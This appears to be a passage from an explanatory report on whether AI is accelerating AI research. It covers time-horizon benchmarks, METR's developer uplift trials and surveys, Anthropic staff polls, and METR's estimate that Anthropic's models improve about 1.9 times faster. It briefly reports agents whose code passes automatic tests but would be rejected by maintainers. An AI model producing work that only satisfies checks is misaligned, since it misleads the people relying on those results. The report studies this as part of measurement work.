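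The way models are trained is a reason to expect the gap between benchmark scores and real research ability to persist. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Evaluators also prefer these tasks because the answers can be checked by computer. A developer can therefore raise its benchmark scores quickly with more reinforcement learning, while its models' judgement about what to research improves more slowly.

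Even in programming, automatic tests may miss what people want. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which an agent's code passes if it satisfies such tests. Maintainers of the software reviewed passing code from recent agents and would have rejected about half of it.

### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

The best evidence would come from real research tasks sorted by length, as METR's tasks are. In September 2026 OpenAI published a chart showing the share of its staff's research tasks that agents completed each month from January to July, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, read the 80% horizon off the chart and concluded that it had stayed near 15 minutes throughout, while benchmark horizons grew several times over.

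Naam's second essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, uses newer OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind. He now puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from general capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

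OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check because it gives success rates for two groups of tasks in March and October. If we treat the groups as tasks of three and six hours, METR's formula gives the time horizons in the last two rows.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 54 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
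| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew to 2.6 times its earlier length in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. OpenAI's claim of rapid progress and Naam's claim of stagnation are therefore both fair descriptions of the same data. Agents now sometimes finish long tasks they used to fail, but they still fail one in five of the short ones. The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in either group, so they are much less certain than the 50% horizons.

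The size of Naam's gap is less certain than its direction. Part of the gap comes from how human time is measured. If OpenAI measures tasks by the time its own researchers would take, and METR by the time a newcomer would take, Kwa and colleagues' comparison would predict a factor of 5 to 18. That would leave a gap of roughly two to seven times at OpenAI. The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also extrapolated from general scores, not measured on METR's tasks.

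The OpenAI series is not a controlled test either. The company warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). These changes could also hide real progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems of the same length.

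In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The last group is software engineering, the skill that benchmarks measure most, so the results do not fit neatly into a pattern in which agents can code but lack judgement.

### Whether well-specified work is enough

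Someone can accept all of this and still think research scores are important as a warning. As METR argued in its review of Anthropic's report, AI systems could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. In METR's interviews about the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent that could test ideas with little human effort would save that time, even if its own ideas were unoriginal. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on an agreed metric. They also mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks.

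On this view, an 80% success rate is too strict a standard when checking is quick. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, needs half an hour to check the result, and does the work herself if it is wrong. At March's success rate of 23%, the task takes her 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours on average, a saving of 6%. At October's 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. Her savings more than quadrupled, although the 80% horizon hardly changed. If checking takes two hours, however, she loses time at both success rates. Open-ended work tends to be slow to check, so the reply applies best to tasks that already resemble those in benchmarks.

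The work that people still do and the supply of computing power would limit any such speed-up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects both constraints, and expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' work. Even a limited speed-up could matter for the safety frameworks' tests of pace. So rising scores on well-defined tasks can signal that research is about to speed up, even if they are poor evidence that AI systems are about to do research alone.

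The boundary between the two kinds of work may also be moving. Infobae reports that OpenAI asked researchers on its recent models where the main ideas came from. Staff who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every main idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas. These are recollections from a few staff at a company with an interest in the answer, and no task suite measures what they describe.

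## Do uplift studies and staff surveys show how much faster research goes?

A task score describes what a model can do alone, but people still do much of AI research, with AI helping them. To find out how much faster their work goes, somebody has to compare people who have AI with people who don't, or ask researchers what difference it makes. METR has done both, and its results suggest that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Most of the figures from inside AI companies depend on that judgement.

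### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe METR's trial of 16 experienced open-source programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers worked on large, mature projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each of them listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on each job. It paid them $150 an hour. The programmers reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, and Claude models that were among the best available at the time.

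In METR's study, the programmers described the jobs before a coin toss decided whether they would have AI, so the job was the same either way. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished submissions, which AI can raise without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code.

In METR's trial, jobs took programmers 19% longer with AI, which would stretch the average two-hour job to about 2 hours 23 minutes. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine-learning specialists METR asked were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The programmers' forecasts of how long each job would take matched the actual times fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without), so they could tell longer jobs from shorter ones even though they misjudged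 the effect of AI.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were very large, averaging over a million lines of code, and depended on unwritten knowledge. The AI was unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The programmers were also too optimistic about the AI, which probably led them to use it where it didn't help.

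The trial is weak evidence about AI today because its models are long out of date, the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues said their results were compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between what participants believed and what the trial measured, even though they had just spent many hours using the tools.

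### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and the new programmers' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this largely on talking to them and calls the trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

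The people and tasks likely to show the largest gains were missing. A growing share of programmers said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some from taking part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

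For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't speed up the other five, so it saves her 40% of her time overall. If she keeps the five faster tasks out of the trial, METR measures no saving. METR thinks the real bias was smaller because only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing, but the missing programmers were probably the heaviest users of AI.

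Measuring time has become harder too. When a programmer works on something else while an agent does a task, it is unclear how many hours to record for either. Some people were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and people. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and, using assumptions that deliberately favour high speed-ups, reaches about 20%. This is a rough estimate for late 2025, and AI has improved a good deal since, but it is far below the speed-ups people were reporting for themselves within a few months.

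The refusals don't show a large speed-up, because people may want to use AI for other reasons. In the first trial, many programmers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, and some said that working with AI took less effort.

METR has considered several new designs. It could run shorter experiments at higher pay, or assign fixed tasks so that participants can't withhold any, although fixed tasks would lose much of the realism that made the first trial persuasive. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or without AI, but then even more people would probably refuse to take part, and the estimate would be noisier because programmers differ so much.

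### Asking 349 technical workers

Surveys avoid the refusals because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 people, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful a person's work has become to them, their team or their managers.

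How much AI speeds up a task can be very different from how much it speeds up the research. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data in one hour, when it would have taken her 16 by hand, has done that task 16 times as fast. But her project has gained very little, because the display wasn't worth two days of her time and she wouldn't have built it by hand.

The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of these questions should have given almost the same result, because someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work would have produced about half as much value last month without it. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, which suggests that many people were guessing.

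METR gives other reasons to discount the figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, and METR suspected that this person had gained more in quantity than in value.

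Nobody knows how large a correction these answers need. In the 2025 trial, people thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so their estimates were about 1.5 times the measured figure. The same correction would reduce METR's median speed-up from 3 to 2. But the error could easily have grown or shrunk as the tools improved, and METR has no recent trial good enough to check this.

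### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and was not very close to doing so. Because its tests of AI research had saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

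METR saw the questions and found several faults. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but a 45% chance of replacing researchers within three months would not be a very low risk.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees in the title and opening line that it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

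Five of the 16 people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had changed their minds, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

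The follow-up could bias the result even without pressure on employees. Some probably misread the question in ways that made the model look too capable, and others in ways that made it look too weak, but Anthropic gave only the people with worrying answers a chance to correct themselves.

METR recommended adding an answer option such as "less than 1%", surveying more people, using neutral wording and recording how long each person had used the model. These changes would have made the survey more informative, but METR also doubted that employees could judge the upper limit of a model's abilities when they had barely used it, and a larger sample doesn't solve that problem.

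### From one person's speed to a company's

Anthropic has also run quick polls of its staff on Slack. In a spring 2026 poll of 130 people about Claude Mythos Preview, the reported productivity gain was about 4 times. By October the figure for the strongest internal model was about 12 times, which The Indian Express reports was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because individual uplift is not the same as acceleration of the whole company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

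Individual and company-wide speedups would still differ even if everyone answered the poll accurately. Suppose half of a researcher's work becomes 10 times faster and the rest does not change. A ten-hour project now takes 5.5 hours, five for the unchanged half and half an hour for the other, so it goes about 1.8 times faster. If she was thinking about the faster half when she answered, she could honestly have said 10.

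In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and however large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when p is one half. The same limit applies across a company, where faster staff still have to wait for colleagues to check results and agree on what to train next.

This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that they don't. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only let her double the time she spent on everything else, so her research and her code could at most double. The 8-fold increase means that either extra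 code can partly replace other kinds of work, or much of the extra code has little value.

Kwa's simplest model assumes partial replacement and uses a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

U is the factor by which a researcher's useful output grows, M is the factor by which her code output grows, and β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8. Kwa found that U hardly changes if code replaces other work somewhat more or less easily than this formula assumes. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and to around 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. His central estimate is that coding tools alone multiply useful output by about 2.5.

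Kwa got the value of β by asking people what seemed reasonable, and his estimate depends heavily on it. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding, the simple formula would give 2 instead of 2.8. He also warns that staff may write code that contributes little, partly because writing it has become fun, and he says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Still, his method has an advantage over a poll because it doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity.

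### Serial labour acceleration

Part of the disagreement is about what "4 times as productive" means. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to settle this in April 2026 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It prefers a measure called serial labour acceleration. A company has a serial labour acceleration of X if having all its AI tools is worth as much to it as having every employee do everything, including meetings, reading and thinking, X times as fast without them.

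Other readings of the same claim are much weaker. The company might value its AI tools as much as having four times as many staff, but that many staff would speed up research less than fourfold, because they have to coordinate and can't split up one person's thinking. Or the staff might mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, but much of that work may be things like the researcher's data display, which nobody would have bothered to make before. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think in roughly this way.

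Redwood's best guess for serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x, against the reported 4x. It had no inside data and described the guess as low-confidence and imprecise. If Redwood had come to believe the acceleration was really fourfold, it would have cut its estimate of the time until AI systems match people at AI research from five years to about two and a half.

Redwood also worked out what such an acceleration would do to AI progress. It assumed that about two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. Faster staff help only with the algorithms, and they still need computing power for experiments. This gives

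P = (2/3) × X^0.55 + 1/3

where P is the pace of AI progress compared with the pace without AI help. The table applies the formula to four of the estimates, treating the staff polls as if they measured serial labour acceleration.

| Serial labour acceleration | Source of the figure | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's estimate, April 2026 | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, July 2026 | 1.4 times |
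| 4 | Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | 1.8 times |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 2.9 times |

Large differences in uplift produce much smaller differences in progress, so it is hard to infer uplift from progress. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With an exponent of 0.3, a twelvefold acceleration implies progress at 1.7 times the old pace, and with 0.7 it implies 4.1 times.

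Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its November assessment, reasoned in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She started from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Training runs were not growing any faster, so algorithms would have to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour, and her rough final estimate was 10 times.

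Cotra remarks that this fits surprisingly well with the staff's figure of 12. The match only weakly supports the polls, because she also says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible. Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress are far from hers. Redwood's was about 5, and it put the estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around 8. In April, Anthropic said that doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would be 40 if it was seeing 4. Redwood was very sceptical that a 40-fold serial labour acceleration would only double the pace, and thought Anthropic might be using a model of AI progress quite different from the public ones.

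### Whether uplift forecasts later capability

An uplift figure could be an early sign of more capable models, because researchers who work faster now should produce better models later. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing measured uplift with the growth in capability that followed.

The events of 2026 are the closest thing we have to a test. Redwood's April estimate implied that AI was speeding up progress by about a fifth. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either. In November, METR's estimate was 1.9 times. The sceptics were probably right that 4 overstated serial labour acceleration in the spring, but a forecast based on their lower figure would have missed most of the acceleration that followed.

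The polls may have measured change in uplift better than its level. If staff always overstate their gains by the same factor, comparing two polls cancels that factor out, and a rise from 4 to 12 means that uplift really tripled. But nobody has shown that the factor is constant, and Anthropic polled staff about different models, possibly with different people answering. METR's figure of 1.9 also covers the period from October 2025, so the spring poll could not have predicted the part of the acceleration that came before it.

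The 349 people in METR's survey estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR plans to ask them again and compare their predictions with their later answers. This would show whether people can forecast their own reports, but not whether those reports are a good predictor of better AI models, since most participants don't build any.

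Trials would be more trustworthy than surveys but may be too slow to give much warning. METR began its second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The time horizon of the best models probably doubled at least once in between. An uplift study also needs a finished model and people who have learnt to use it, so it can only start after the capability exists. Measuring uplift in biology requires separate trials with people doing biological work.

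A proper test would ask the same staff the same careful questions about each new model, then check whether a rise in uplift came before faster improvement in later models. Forecasts based on uplift would also have to be more accurate than forecasts that extended the old trend. At present, only the AI companies could run this test, because only they know both how their staff work and how good their unreleased models are.

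## What company data say about faster research and faster progress

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to many of its internal records, including the scores of unreleased models and figures on training compute. In its assessment of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The evidence for the estimate is much firmer than for the guess.

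### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that they saw benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in many areas, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. They also saw how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms had used computing power over the years.

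METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. During talks with Anthropic, one member of the team received a job offer from the company, which the member declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check could have been useful, because a company that moves computing power from safety to capabilities will improve its models faster even if AI does no more of the research.

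METR thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the opening of METR's report, explains why. Progress depends heavily on computing power, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so a company could speed up sharply only by greatly increasing some other research input. METR therefore had to look for such an increase as well as measure the pace.

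### How the index produces 1.9

METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and estimates all of them together from the models' results. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

p = σ(C − D)

where σ is the same curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model that is exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50%. Because the method estimates difficulty separately, it can compare two models that took different tests, provided that enough other models link the tests together.

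Plotting each model's C against its date gives a line whose slope is the pace of progress. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the later pace would be 1.9 times the earlier one. According to NDTV, METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ratio unchanged, but the comparison assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Saturation makes that assumption hard to check. Under the formula, a model 3 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and one 4 units above scores 98%, so a few faulty questions could hide the difference. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

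The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the statistical uncertainty in one version of the analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed about parts of the evidence.

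Much of the case for a lasting change of pace comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that argument much harder to sustain, but three models built within a few months at one company are a small sample.

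### Catching up with the frontier

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR also warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the best models in the industry gain 15 points a year throughout, while one company gains only 10 a year for two years and falls 10 points behind. If the company then gains 19 a year, it is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but it is still catching up, and the frontier is moving no faster. Anthropic's safety policy partly guards against mistaking catch-up for faster progress at the frontier by comparing the current pace with the fastest that the company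 has sustained without much AI help.

How fast progress looks with Claude Mythos depends on the comparison. On Anthropic's index, the model appeared to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months. On Ramez Naam's chart comparing it with models from OpenAI and Google, it looked roughly on trend. A commenter on Todd's newsletter explained that the index and the chart used the same Anthropic scores, which Naam had converted to Epoch's scale.

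The best score on Epoch AI's own index, which covers public models, has risen more steadily than Anthropic's index, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the best public score had accelerated from October 2025 as much as Anthropic's index did, Astra would have scored about 177.

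Both indices could be right. Epoch's best score can come from any company, so it doesn't necessarily rise faster when one company catches up. Epoch's index also includes models only after their release, and Anthropic's recent gains are largely in unreleased models. The tests differ too, and Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding agents are more likely to speed up AI research.

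For wider risk, how fast the most capable models improve matters more than how fast any one company's models do. If Anthropic is only closing a gap, it will not bring about dangerous capabilities sooner than its rivals would have. If its internal models are pulling ahead of all public ones, Epoch's index will show this only when Anthropic or a competitor releases something comparable. The public trend through September is consistent with either case.

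METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates showed signs of rising further in recent months, and more automation of research could push them higher. The index had also sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects. In the other direction, NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* reports METR's concern that the acceleration might be confined to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR separately found that models were still poor at designing useful evaluations, which makes this a serious possibility.

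### Why the cause is harder to find than the slope

A rough calculation supports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If the old pace is 1, then on Redwood Research's assumptions larger training runs contribute 0.33 of it and better algorithms 0.67. If the contribution from algorithms stayed the same, the contribution from training runs would have to rise to 1.23, 3.7 times its earlier level, for the pace to reach 1.9. If Anthropic had previously tripled its training compute every year, it would now have to multiply it by about 58 every year. METR had the company's training figures, and an increase that large would be obvious in them.

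If training compute kept to its old trend, algorithms must have improved about 2.4 times as fast as before. AI may have caused this by making researchers more productive, but Anthropic may also have hired more people, run more experiments or found an unusually good idea.

The last of these has a precedent. Epoch AI found that the growth rate of its index rose by 90% in April 2024, almost exactly the size of METR's acceleration. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to developers' greater use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress on a capability index, even if AI did little of the research behind it.

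METR used interviews, surveys and internal records to estimate AI's share of the acceleration. Staff told it that AI was helping researchers far more than it was making discoveries alone, although they described early signs that this could change. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. Its estimate of about 80% is for October 2026 and doesn't describe the whole year. If the current pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

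Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives AI too much credit. He distinguishes the computing power that trains a finished model from the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a model developed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

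S = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here S is the pace of improvement in algorithms, L is research labour, including AI labour, and C is computing power for experiments. (This C is not the capability score in the index.) For algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast, L must be about 4.9 times as large if C has not changed, or L and C must each be 2.4 times as large if they have grown together.

In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the change on a logarithmic scale and experiments for 45%. If 20% of the acceleration came from other causes, as METR's figure implies, AI labour's share would be 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

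But the labour share isn't the same as the difference AI made. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because its AI tools had given researchers more to test, AI would be responsible for both the extra labour and the extra experiments. If Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway, Tadepalli's lower figure is closer to the truth. Even complete spending records can't show which is the case, because that depends on what the company would have done without AI.

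How much AI has contributed to faster progress makes little difference to the current pace, but it affects what happens next. If better models are the main cause, each generation could help developers build the next one sooner, and the pace could keep rising. If the main cause is a large increase in experiments, the pace will depend on whether Anthropic can keep increasing them. Tadepalli thinks the disagreement over the cause strengthens the case for regulation that limits the computing power used in research.

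### Did code and research leadership move first?

Anthropic's measures of AI use could give earlier warning than its index, because researchers must use a tool before it can speed up the next model. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

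In September, Anthropic added a measure of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people still supervising. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August.

| Measure | When it began to rise | Latest published level |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer | 2025, then faster in 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 |
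| Growth rate of Anthropic's capability index | October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | After February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The two code measures moved up to about eight months before the index, as we would expect if AI coding tools sped up research, which then produced better models. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which weakens this explanation for the period when the code measures might have given warning. The rise in code was also gradual, whereas analysts chose October 2025 as a dividing line after seeing the scores.

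Someone who correctly read the code figures as a warning still could not have worked out the size of the acceleration from them. Anthropic says that an eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of code written by Claude also can't rise above 100%, so after May 2026 it could grow by at most 20 percentage points, however much faster research became.

The research-leadership measure lagged the acceleration that began in October 2025. It could still predict a later one, since a company where AI directs more of the work may be able to run more projects at once. If the measure keeps rising while the index grows no faster than it does now, it is a poor predictor of progress. It would deserve more trust if growth on the index rises again some months after the measure does, and by more than expected from the old trend and the growth in experiments.

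The measure still has two weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so a change in the rating model could look like a change in research. The share also doesn't measure how valuable each piece of work was. For example, if a project led by a person adds one unit of progress to the next model and a project led by Claude adds a quarter of a unit, then Claude leading 26 projects out of 100 would account for 6.5 units out of 80.5, or about 8%. METR's interviews give some reason to expect such a gap, because METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

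Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But the easiest tasks to automate may well go first, in which case the extrapolation would overestimate how quickly the rest will follow. It could also underestimate the pace if a new model suddenly proves able to direct whole projects.

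### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the removals affected METR's findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks.

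An outsider making a forecast would want these figures most. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about several bottlenecks as it learnt more and was not confident in its final view. Without the details, readers can't judge whether METR was right or notice when one of the bottlenecks starts to limit progress.

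Mowshowitz suspects that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. METR says that private evidence informed its conclusions, but that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. This evidence could therefore raise an outsider's confidence in METR's estimate without making the estimate much more precise.

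Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Helping others go faster is a real harm if faster progress is dangerous, but a company concerned about safety and one concerned only about competition would both want to keep this information secret. METR said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its public complaints may be milder than its private ones.

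The redactions matter especially for early warning. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) asked for evidence that would serve as "more leading indicators" of AI progress. By October it had seen forecasts and intermediate measures that might serve this purpose, but the public saw mainly a benchmark trend, which changes only after the research is done.

A company's own summaries can leave out the same information. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public version said that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher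 figure plausible. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish, in the weeks after METR's report, its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. That analysis will be more useful as a check on METR if it includes the intermediate figures and not only a new headline estimate.

### Faster general progress and particular dangers

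METR studied Anthropic because a strong acceleration could suddenly bring extreme and dangerous capabilities. But METR's benchmark estimate measures the pace of progress on a mixture of general tasks, and doesn't show that any particular dangerous capability has grown faster.

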